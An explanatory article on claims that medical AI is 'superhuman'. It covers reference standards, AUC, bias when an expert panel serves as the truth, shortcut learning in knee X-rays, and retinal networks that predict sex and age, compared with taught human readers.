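# Superhuman AI in medicine: tasks experts never practice versus tasks they perform

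## The two claims and what would prove each

Medical AI systems take a scan, a photograph or a written case and return a diagnosis, a measurement or a probability. Today most are neural networks trained on large sets of examples. Since the late 2010s researchers have reported that some of these systems outperform people, and such results are now commonly called "superhuman." The word covers two rather different kinds of result. A network can tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists don't learn to do this and have little reason to, since the patient's sex is already on the chart. A network can also find cancer in a mammogram, which radiologists train for years to do and do routinely in their work.

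Reading sex from a retina is an unpracticed task, a prediction that experts neither train for nor make in their work. Finding cancer on a mammogram is a practiced task, a judgment that experts train for and make routinely. There is one claim to test for each:

- **The unpracticed-task claim:** an AI system makes some prediction more accurately than clinicians can, where clinicians have never learned to make it.
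- **The practiced-task claim:** an AI system makes some judgment more accurately than the clinicians whose job is to make it.

Both claims tend to reach the public as "AI beats doctors". But outperforming people at a task they have never tried is little evidence of how the same system would compare with specialists at the tasks they perform.

### Where the right answer comes from

To score a human or a machine, researchers need a right answer for each case. The method they use to determine it is the reference standard. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* lists another test (such as histology), a combination of tests, and the consensus of a panel as possible reference standards.

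The simplest reference standard is a record, such as the age and sex in a patient's file, which can be looked up without interpreting an image. Few diseases have a record like that. For a suspected tumor, the closest equivalent is histopathology, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. Researchers can also wait to see who turns out to be ill, or check a less accurate test against a more accurate one, such as a plain X-ray against a CT scan. When none of these methods is available, they ask several experts to agree on a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, attribute the need for such panels to the lack of a single error-free test for most conditions.

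All of these have gaps. Doctors take biopsies from what looks suspicious, so a cancer that everyone overlooked never reaches the pathologist. Follow-up can catch it, but not every study includes follow-up. Of the 13 studies in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry, while the other six reported only the cancers that screening had found. Money also limits how many scans experts can re-read. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, on blood clots in the lungs, consultant radiologists re-read 200 of 5,042 scans: the 93 that the software had flagged and 107 that it had not. To get figures for the whole set, the researchers assumed that every unreviewed negative was a true negative.

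A reference standard is independent truth if it does not rest on the judgment of the kind of expert being compared with the AI. A biopsy result is therefore independent truth when an AI is compared with radiologists. But when an AI that reads microscope slides is compared with pathologists, another pathologist's reading of the same slide is not independent.

An independent reference standard can still be inaccurate. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) distinguish independence from accuracy in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In human cadavers, cone-beam CT (a three-dimensional dental scan) detected 89% of the disease that tissue confirmed, and a single digital X-ray detected 27%. CT is therefore a much better check on an X-ray reading than a second X-ray reading would be, but it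 still misses about a tenth of the disease. They also warn that a label can accurately identify the wrong thing. A network trained to find dark areas around a root will find them, but some of them are cysts or tumors.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags: if 100 patients have cancer and the test flags 90, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears: if 900 are healthy and the test clears 810, specificity is also 90%. (In this example half of the 180 alarms are false, because healthy people so outnumber the sick.)

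Sensitivity or specificity alone can mislead badly. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a trial of three general-purpose AI models on 120 dental X-rays. One had a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of 13%, because it classified nearly every image as diseased. Another had a specificity of 98% but found only a fifth of the disease.

Most AI systems return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in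 three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Clinicians do not usually give scores. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" produces one sensitivity and one specificity, so there is no ROC curve to compare with the AI's. In *Phronesis of AI in radiology*, a critique of superhuman claims that included their own work, Gichoya, Nuthakki and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers discarded the degrees of confidence radiologists express in phrases like "most consistent with". A fairer comparison either asks radiologists for graded answers or sets the AI's cut-off so that its specificity matches theirs and then compares sensitivity.

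### Two requirements, and which studies meet them

To show that an AI exceeds experts, researchers need correct answers established independently of the experts' judgment. Otherwise, they can't distinguish an AI that improves on the experts from one that merely differs from them. They also need to measure how well people skilled at that specific task perform on the same cases, which is called a human baseline.

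Studies of tasks that experts never practice usually have correct answers to score a model against, but no measurement of how well experts do. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex and compared it with 0.50, the value for guessing. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, did similar work with images of the front of the eye. They took age and sex from electronic health records and tested no clinicians. In *The German National Cohort*, researchers trained retinal models for age, sex and blood pressure and compared them with earlier models. The purpose of these studies was to find out what the images contain, so the lack of a comparison with experts is not a fault. But the claim that the models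 are "better than ophthalmologists" is an inference from the fact that ophthalmologists do not do these tasks, not a measurement.

Studies of practiced tasks commonly lack a reference standard that is independent of expert judgment. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, four radiologists and an AI service read the same 229 CT examinations, which provides a proper human baseline, but the reference standard was the consensus of two senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 110 photographs, and the chatbot's answer counted as correct only when it matched theirs, so it could at best tie with them. According to a published commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, that study took the majority view of the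 readers as the right answer and included the AI under test in the majority vote.

Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed the methods of 44 dental AI studies. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the AI received. Six used an independent reference suited to detecting disease at the time of the image. These proportions can't be generalized to radiology as a whole, because the studies cover only one part of dentistry and the reviewers did not screen the literature systematically.

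The choice of reference can matter a great deal. Alkhattab and Bokhary found one commercial product family that researchers had tested both ways. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% against CT scans that two specialists read blind. Clinicians reading the X-rays reached 65.3% against the CT scans. Because specialists still read the scans, this reference is independent only in a looser sense, but it is useful because it draws on an image neither the AI nor the clinicians had. The two tests also differed in size, design and patients, and the first covered only 60 teeth, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies*, a meta-analysis of gut imaging, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Pooled sensitivity was 90.5% in studies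 that used expert opinion as the reference and 79.8% (confidence interval 38% to 96%) in those that used histopathology, though specificity was, if anything, higher against histopathology.

Some researchers keep the two standards separate. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of tumors on the surface of the eye, treats agreement with specialists and agreement with pathology results as different outcomes. The three specialists gave their consensus before they saw any pathology report.

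### What happens when a panel is the truth

Take 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a panel that is right on 900 of them. An AI is right 95% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the panel's. It agrees with the panel when both are right and also when both are wrong, since with two possible answers two wrong judges must have given the same one. The rate of agreement is therefore

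0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

Now suppose a human expert who trained in the same school as the panel is right only 88% of the time. The expert makes the same mistakes as the panel on the 100 cases the panel gets wrong, and is also wrong on 20 others. They disagree only on those 20, so they agree on 98% of cases.

| Judge | Right in truth | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 90% |
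| The AI, with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| The expert, who shares the panel's errors | 88% | 98% |

If a study used the panel's answers as the truth, the expert would appear to beat the AI by 12 points, when the AI is 7 points better. In 95 of the AI's 140 apparent errors, the AI is right and the panel is wrong. Even a judge who got every case right would score lower than the expert when measured against this panel.

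*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed that, under certain conditions, agreement with people can prove that a machine is better than they are. Its first result is that a machine's agreement with the pooled human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that, on the cases the pooled labels get wrong, the machine gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The AI above meets this condition because it is right on 95 of the 100 cases the panel got wrong, so its 86% agreement is a valid lower bound on its true accuracy of 95%. The expert is wrong on all 100, so the condition fails, and the expert's 98% agreement is higher than their true accuracy of 88%.

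Their second result gives an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy. If annotators tend to be right on the same cases, then two annotators who are each right with probability *p* must agree at least *p*² of the time. Two equally accurate annotators who agree on 81% of cases can therefore each be right on at most 90%. If the lower bound on the machine's accuracy is above the annotators' upper bound, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator, and this can be shown without knowing any of the true answers. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 90.4% and the best model's at no less than 91.9%.

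The weak point is the condition about errors, which nobody can check without some true answers. Xu and colleagues confirmed it on toy problems, in which people judged the most common color or shape in a picture, and they advise collecting a small set of true answers before relying on it elsewhere. This caution is warranted in medicine because an AI that learns from radiologists' labels may well learn to miss what they miss, and both the AI and the panel will miss a lesion that does not show on an X-ray.

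Statisticians knew the problem from ordinary diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have 96% because its results and those of the reference test are moderately correlated among the sick. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, found that dependent errors can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on how common the disease is, how accurate the test is and how strongly the errors are correlated. When the test and reference both have 80% sensitivity and specificity and their errors overlap moderately, the study design understates sensitivity if the disease is rare and overstates it if the disease is common. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with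 an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly once the errors were dependent.

Alkhattab and Bokhary worked out how large the effect could be for a network that simply imitates its human labelers. Its true sensitivity would be

Se(true) = Se(AI) × Se(human) + (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(human)),

where Se(AI) and Sp(AI) are the sensitivity and specificity that a study reports against the human labels, and Se(human) is the labelers' own sensitivity to the disease. The first term counts the disease that the labelers saw and the network repeats; the second counts what they missed and the network flags by accident. With a reported sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and labelers who see 27% of the disease, the answer is about 26%. They offer this as a scenario only, since a real network may find some of what its labelers missed, and no study that uses the labelers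 as truth could detect that.

### Better than which humans?

Even when the truth is established independently, "better than experts" can mean several things. The weakest common meaning is better than the average reader. Xu and colleagues define their average annotator as one drawn at random from the group, and an AI can beat that average while losing to several members of the group. People's scores often vary widely. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave five people a set of hard exam questions. Without help, one of them scored 84% and the other four 57%. The high scorer also beat the language model in the experiment, which the group's average alone would not show.

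Outperforming the best reader is a much harder standard, and it is the one that "superhuman" suggests. The reader who scores highest in a group on one set of cases was probably a little lucky, so a sound test uses one set to pick the best reader and a different set to compare that reader with the AI.

Comparing an AI with routine care is different from comparing it with clinicians in an experiment. Most of the evidence on practiced tasks comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians and an AI judge the same cases outside routine care. At work a radiologist has earlier scans, the patient's history and often a colleague to ask, but also interruptions, fatigue and a queue. Routine care may therefore be better or worse than the same people's performance in an experiment. The study of lung clots made the comparison with routine care directly, by checking the software against the reports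 that the hospital's radiologists had originally issued. Few products on the market have had such tests. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the submissions for 717 radiology devices that the US regulator had authorized up to June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 5% of them prospectively, on patients enrolled as the study went along, and 8% with a human operator involved.

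### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors at the task. The usual definition comes from Bowman and colleagues, whose stated aim is sound oversight even where systems "outperform our best experts". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this alongside an older definition, from 2016, which is about making limited human attention sufficient for training.

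The choice of claim matters because the supervisor's position is very different in each case. Someone checking an AI that identifies sex from retinal images can't do the task themselves, but can look up the answer. Someone checking an AI that reads mammograms has years of practice and an opinion about each case, but may wait a long time for a biopsy or cancer registry to settle a disagreement. If the supervisor settles it sooner by asking a panel of colleagues, the table above applies. The judge who is right 88% of the time scores higher than the AI that is right 95% of the time, so the AI seems to need correction.

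## Predicting sex and age from images: studies without a human comparison

The best-known result on an unpracticed task comes from a retinal study by Poplin and colleagues, most of them at Google. It appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. Doctors already knew that high blood pressure can leave visible damage in the retina. The researchers wanted to know whether a retinal photograph also held enough information to estimate a person's risk of heart disease, so they trained networks to predict the factors normally used in that estimate, including age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. Sex was one of the easiest to predict. A later study led by eye doctors, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), called this prediction "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers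 looking at retinas.

### How the network learned

UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, supplied 96,082 of the photographs. These came from 48,101 people, most of them white and fairly healthy. EyePACS, a US service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, supplied about 1.7 million more, taken with several makes of camera. These came from 236,234 patients, more than half of them Hispanic.

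Each photograph carried labels from the person's record. The network began with 22 million numerical settings at random values. The training program compared its prediction for each image with the recorded label and adjusted the settings slightly to reduce the error. The researchers repeated this over the whole collection, stopped when performance on a held-back set of images no longer improved, and averaged the output of ten networks. They did not specify which parts of the eye to use. No ophthalmologist's opinion entered the labels, so the reference standard for age and sex is independent of expert judgment.

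They then tested the networks on 12,026 other Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. The table gives the Biobank results. The baseline is guessing for yes-or-no targets and, for measurements, the average error from predicting the group's mean for everyone.

| Target | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
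| Age | Mean error | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Mean error | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | Mean error | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg |
| Body mass index | Mean error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The paper's abstract gives 11.23 mmHg for systolic pressure. The network predicted sex and age much better than the other variables. Its error for age was less than half that of predicting the group's mean for everyone, but its error for body mass index was only slightly lower than that baseline. Its blood pressure estimates leveled off above about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the highest readings. On the EyePACS patients, the AUC for sex was again 0.97, and the error for age was 3.42 years.

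*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes its AUC of 0.97 as an accuracy of up to 97%, but AUC is not the percentage of people the network gets right. That percentage, the accuracy, is usually lower. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020), a similar study in Qatar, reports an accuracy of 93% and an AUC of 0.97. The best networks in *The German National Cohort* had an accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.92.

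### The one target that doctors do estimate

Doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease as part of their work, often with a calculator that combines factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the photograph alone, which Biobank participants would have a major cardiac event within five years. They compared the network with SCORE, a European risk calculator. Of the 11,835 people in the test set with no earlier event, 105 had one within the five years.

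The network's AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74), and the calculator's was 0.72 (0.67 to 0.76). There were too few events to tell which was better. Combining the photograph with SCORE gave 0.72, no improvement on SCORE alone. Age, systolic pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking together also gave 0.72, and adding the photograph raised this to 0.73.

Age alone gave 0.66. Since a network can estimate age from the retina quite well, much of its success at predicting cardiac events may come from age, which is already in the patient's file. The calculator was probably also at a disadvantage, because UK Biobank's cholesterol measurements were not yet available and the researchers presumably had to leave them out.

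A later system did better against a formula. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) used 165,907 retinal images from 47,236 patient visits and reported predictions up to 12% more accurate than a score derived from the Framingham equations, another standard calculator. The system also received each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, so the gain did not come from the images alone. Both studies compared a network only with a formula, so we can't tell from them how it would compare with a cardiologist who had examined the patient.

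### Replications

Korot and colleagues tested whether clinicians could build such a model without writing any code. They gave 173,819 Biobank photographs to a Google service that automatically designs and trains a network. On later Biobank images, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. One of these images came from a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network predicted the genetic sex, so its answer counted as an error.

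The network's accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs of 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It was 69.4% in the 108 eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the center of the retina that gives the sharpest vision, and 85.4% in the 144 eyes without it. Women made up 54% of the Moorfields group, so a program that always answered "female" would have been right about 54% of the time. The network still did better than that in diseased eyes, but by much less than one would expect from an AUC of 0.93.

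Researchers elsewhere trained their own networks on other populations. Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, used photographs from a South Korean hospital and reported AUCs above 0.96 for sex. They seem to have split the images at random rather than by person, so some people may appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the AUCs. But the AUCs were also above 0.96 for people with hypertension or diabetes, whom the training set excluded. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, took sex labels from the identity cards of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore. Their AUC was 0.87 for a single photograph and 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs. It was higher in people under 65 than in older people.

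Small collections give much weaker results. *Learning from few examples* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2022) reached an AUC of at most 0.72 with about 2,500 images from Vancouver. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a similar number of photographs of diabetic eye disease and obtained 0.72 to 0.75. They chose men and women with similar ages, ethnicities, blood sugar and disease severity so that the network could not rely on those differences.

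| Study | Population | Training images | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | UK and US | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Kim and colleagues | South Korea | 216,866 | above 0.96 |
| Korot and colleagues | UK | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| *The German National Cohort* | Germany | under 140,000 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Betzler and colleagues | Singapore | 137,511 | 0.87 per image, 0.94 per person |
| Gerrits and colleagues | Qatar | under 12,000 | 0.96 per image, 0.97 per person |
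| Delavari and colleagues | US, diabetic eye disease | 2,071 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Berk and colleagues | Canada | 1,746 | 0.72 |

The Qatari result does not fit the pattern. Gerrits and colleagues attribute it partly to uniform conditions (one type of camera, one building and a fairly homogeneous population) and expected their networks to transfer less well to other groups. In the most recent study, from September 2026, German researchers trained seven kinds of network and found little difference between them. One of the smallest, with 11 million parameters, predicted sex about as well as much larger ones. The researchers describe their results as comparable to the Google figures, which is fair for age but generous for sex, because a network with an AUC of 0.92 ranks a random man and woman the wrong way round 8% of the time, compared with 3% at 0.97.

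Age prediction has held up at least as well. The German networks were off by 2.96 years on average, in people aged 19 to 74. That is more impressive than the original 3.26 years, because ages in this group varied so widely that guessing the mean for everyone would produce an error of around ten years. In August 2026 *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* reported an error of 2.85 years in 71,343 Biobank participants. The gap between predicted and actual age was associated with later cardiovascular disease, dementia and death, so some of this error may reflect the person's health. Accuracy falls in old age, however. Kim and colleagues' network was off by 2.60 years for healthy people aged 30 to 59 and by 4.96 years for those aged 60 and over.

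### Which parts of the retina matter

Researchers usually investigate what a network uses with a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Poplin and colleagues showed heat maps to three ophthalmologists without telling them what each network was predicting. For sex, the ophthalmologists agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. For age, they agreed that it highlighted the vessels in 95%. The ophthalmologists did nothing in the experiment except mark these maps. The maps came from separate, smaller networks, which the researchers trained for this purpose because they were easier to inspect, so the maps are indirect evidence about the networks that produced the scores.

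Removing a region is a more direct test. When Betzler and colleagues used 649 photographs without the optic disc, the AUC dropped to 0.69, and they concluded that the disc is the main structure involved. Korot and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the fovea from their model's failures in eyes with foveal disease. Neither test isolates the structure very well. Photographs without the disc show the edge of the retina and differ in other ways from most training images, and foveal disease can alter much more than the fovea. But an AUC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the disc can't be the only source of information.

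The maps also differ from study to study in the regions they highlight for each sex. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) cites a network whose evidence for "male" came mostly from the optic disc and for "female" from the macula, the central region around the fovea. *Learning from small data*, the published version of the Vancouver study, found maps for men centered on the disc and maps for women spread along the vessels. It also found that a network could misclassify an image and still produce a sensible-looking map for the correct answer.

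Even an accurate heat map shows only where a feature is, not what it is. In experiments on eye photographs, *Mask of Truth* found that a network could rely on the correct region without using the correct feature there. As recently as March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described the features behind sex prediction as elusive.

Men's and women's retinas have anatomical differences that a network could use. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, from May 2026, found that women's retinas are thinner on average, even after adjusting for eye length. Doctors measure thickness with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reviews a study that found an AUC for sex of 0.80 from photographs,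 0.84 from single cross-sections and 0.90 from full OCT volumes, as would be expected if thickness helps. The differences that software can measure in ordinary photographs are smaller. In the German cohort, women had slightly denser vessels and, when young, a slightly smaller hollow in the optic disc. These features overlap a great deal between the sexes, and the network may be combining many weak differences.

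### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A network can score well on a target unrelated to the image. Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback, of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, demonstrated this in December 2024 in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. The two targets they chose were whether a patient avoids beer and whether a patient avoids refried beans, neither of which should be predictable from an image of a knee.

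According to Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, the researchers used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients, collected at five clinical sites by a US study called the Osteoarthritis Initiative. When they enrolled, patients had reported what they ate and drank. The team trained a separate ResNet18, a standard and fairly small network, for each question. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

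The researchers attribute these scores to shortcut learning rather than chance or anatomy: "The models are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer." In shortcut learning, a network meets its training objective by using a simpler pattern that happens to correlate with the label. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* gives differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that clinics place on their images as examples. In earlier work on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the clinical center an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy. They also found that the patients differed considerably from center to center.

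Those two facts are enough to produce a respectable score. Suppose that two clinics each X-ray 1,000 people, and that 60% of patients avoid beer at the first clinic and 30% at the second. A network that recognizes only the clinic gives everyone at the first a high score and everyone at the second a low one. It gives the high score to 600 of the 900 people who avoid beer (67%) and to 400 of the 1,100 who don't (36%). If we count ties as half, the AUC is

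(1 + 0.67 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.65.

The network has not learned anything about beer from the knees, but it would still pass a conventional test on new patients from the same two clinics, because the same pattern holds there.

Dartmouth Health describes attempts to remove the clues as only marginally successful, because a network that could no longer use one pattern would pick up another. Networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Hill said that the problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender". Those clues could themselves help a network predict beer drinking if, for example, men and women drink different amounts.

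### Could the retinal networks be taking a shortcut?

Networks predict some traits from retinal images indirectly, by recognizing a different trait. Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to predict testosterone from the retina, and its predictions explained 54% of the variation between people (an R² of 0.54). Men have far more testosterone than women, so a network could achieve most of this accuracy by recognizing sex. To check, the researchers trained separate networks on women only and on men only, and R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. Halving the data without separating the sexes had reduced R² only to 0.48, so the smaller samples don't explain the drop. The same check on age barely changed the result, so the age network was not relying on sex.

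The knee study matters most for the weaker retinal results. Its AUC of 0.73 for beer is higher than the Google study's 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for cardiac events. The images and patients are different, so this does not prove that the retinal model used shortcuts, but an AUC of about 0.7 is not good evidence by itself that the retina contains the information.

A shortcut is a much less likely explanation for the sex predictions. By the formula above, a single yes-or-no clue would have to be present in about 97% of one sex and 3% of the other to produce an AUC of 0.97. Differences between clinics or cameras would almost never separate men from women that cleanly. The Qatari photographs all came from one building and one type of camera, which rules out the most obvious shortcut of this kind unless, say, men and women attended in separate sessions. Korot and colleagues' network also kept most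 of its accuracy on healthy eyes at another institution with a different model of camera.

Testing a network on outside patients does not always reveal that it relies on misleading clues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that the same clues can appear in both the original and the outside data. In retinal images, one such clue may be image scale. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) suggests that large pretrained networks are sensitive to the retina's size and position in the frame. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, which affects magnification. A network that used this would be relying on a real physical difference between men and women, but it would not have discovered anything about retinal tissue. Whether that counts as being right for the wrong reason depends on what the researchers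 want to claim.

### The missing human score

The replications are strong evidence that photographs of the retina contain information about sex and age, and that a network can learn to extract it from recorded labels alone. Showing this requires correct labels, test images from people who were not in the training data, and some care to rule out shortcuts. Korot and colleagues wrote that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task", but like the Google team, they did not test any. Delavari and colleagues cite an experiment in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance, which would support the unpracticed-task claim.

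Outperforming clinicians would not show that the network beats people skilled at the task, because clinicians do not learn it in their ordinary work. Google trained its networks on about 1.78 million labeled photographs. In the Vancouver team's studies, networks trained on only around 2,000 did far worse, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.75. A fair comparison would therefore have to give the human participants labeled examples and feedback too.

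## What happens when people are taught the unpracticed task

Two research groups have tried teaching people to tell men's eyes from women's in retinal photographs. In both experiments people learned to do this somewhat better than chance, and ophthalmologists did no better than people with no training in eye medicine.

### An online quiz

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* as a letter replying to an earlier paper of the same title. They compared people with a neural network that they trained on 70% of UK Biobank's photographs of the fundus (the back of the eye). On another 10% of the photographs, the network identified the person's sex correctly 82.9% of the time.

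To find something they could teach, the researchers covered one small patch of a photograph at a time with a gray square and recorded how much the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs. They then looked through hundreds of images that the network had classified correctly and noticed that the angles between the blood vessels at the disc differed between men and women. The easiest angle to judge by eye was the one between the upper and lower veins on the side nearest the nose, which tends to be narrower in women.

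The quiz began with a tutorial on this angle and other visible features. Participants then classified 50 practice photographs, finding out after each one whether they were right, and 50 test photographs, for which they received only a final score. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% on the test, which is better than guessing (p = 0.0037), but only by two photographs in 50. Pooling everyone's answers raised accuracy to 58%, and the best participants scored around 70%.

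Luck could account for those best scores. On a test of 50 photographs, the score of someone whose true accuracy is 54% has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If all 210 participants had this accuracy, we would still expect three or four to reach 70%.

Ophthalmologists' scores did not differ significantly from other people's. The letter lists 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, a total of 220, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong. With so few ophthalmologists, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage of two or three points.

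People who took the quiz several times did better. Practice may have helped them, or people who were good at it may have been more likely to come back. Dieck and colleagues also found no significant correlation between people's confidence and the network's confidence on the images people got right, which suggests that people and the network relied at least partly on different features.

### Teaching people what a network had found

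*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance. The Vancouver team used a network to suggest differences between men's and women's retinas, checked which were real, and taught those to people.

The team trained the network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes from a public collection and Vancouver General Hospital. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.66 for the public collection and 0.73 for the hospital. To see what the network had learned, the team used a heat map and a tool that gradually altered a photograph to make the network's output more strongly "male" or "female." The male versions gained extra tubes that resembled blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the female versions faded.

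From these pictures the team wrote down 14 hypotheses specific enough to measure, for example that the optic disc is larger in men. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that had played no part in training the network, and nine showed a significant difference. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. Five held up:

- Men's retinal vessels have a greater total length.
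- They have more branches.
- They have more nodes, the points that join the branches.
- They cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina.
- The area around the optic disc is darker in men.

All five differences were small in the set of 400 photographs, where none was larger than 0.30 standard deviations. The difference in the number of branches was 0.27 in that set, compared with 1.07 in the set of 100. The network had also learned partly from hospital patients whose average age was 82, while the people in the sets of 100 and 400 photographs averaged 43, according to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, the preprint of this study. Some of what the network learned from older eyes may not hold in younger ones.

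The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. On each trial, a participant saw a man's retina and a woman's side by side and had to pick the man's (a two-alternative forced choice). Everyone judged 100 pairs without feedback, received about 15 minutes of teaching, and judged 100 pairs again. The teaching was a short illustrated presentation of the features, followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

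| Group | Before teaching | Practice, with feedback | After teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Laypeople | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The scores before teaching provide the human baseline that was missing from the studies in the previous section. Neither group did significantly better than guessing. The spread of the ophthalmologists' scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 54%, so any ability they had before teaching was very slight.

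The practice scores are harder to interpret. Participants got feedback only after each choice, so it could not have helped them judge that pair. People who had really reached 75% or 80% should also have stayed near that level in the test that followed. Perhaps the practice pairs were clearer examples, though nothing in the paper suggests this. The laypeople's lead during practice was statistically significant, but it disappeared in the final test.

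No untaught group repeated the test, so some of the improvement could have come from familiarity, though a gain of 14 points from repeating a test without feedback would be surprising. No participant stood out. The standard deviation of the final scores was about 4 points in both groups, and chance alone would produce nearly 5 on a test of 100 pairs. Participants' scores on a general test of visual memory for unfamiliar objects did not predict how much they improved.

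### Comparing a forced choice with an AUC

An AUC for sex measures how often a network ranks a random man's photograph above a random woman's, and people do the same task in a forced-choice trial. If participants pick whichever photograph looks more male to them, the proportion they get right is their AUC. The ophthalmologists' 65.9% therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, about the same as the network's on the public photographs and somewhat below its 0.73 on the hospital's.

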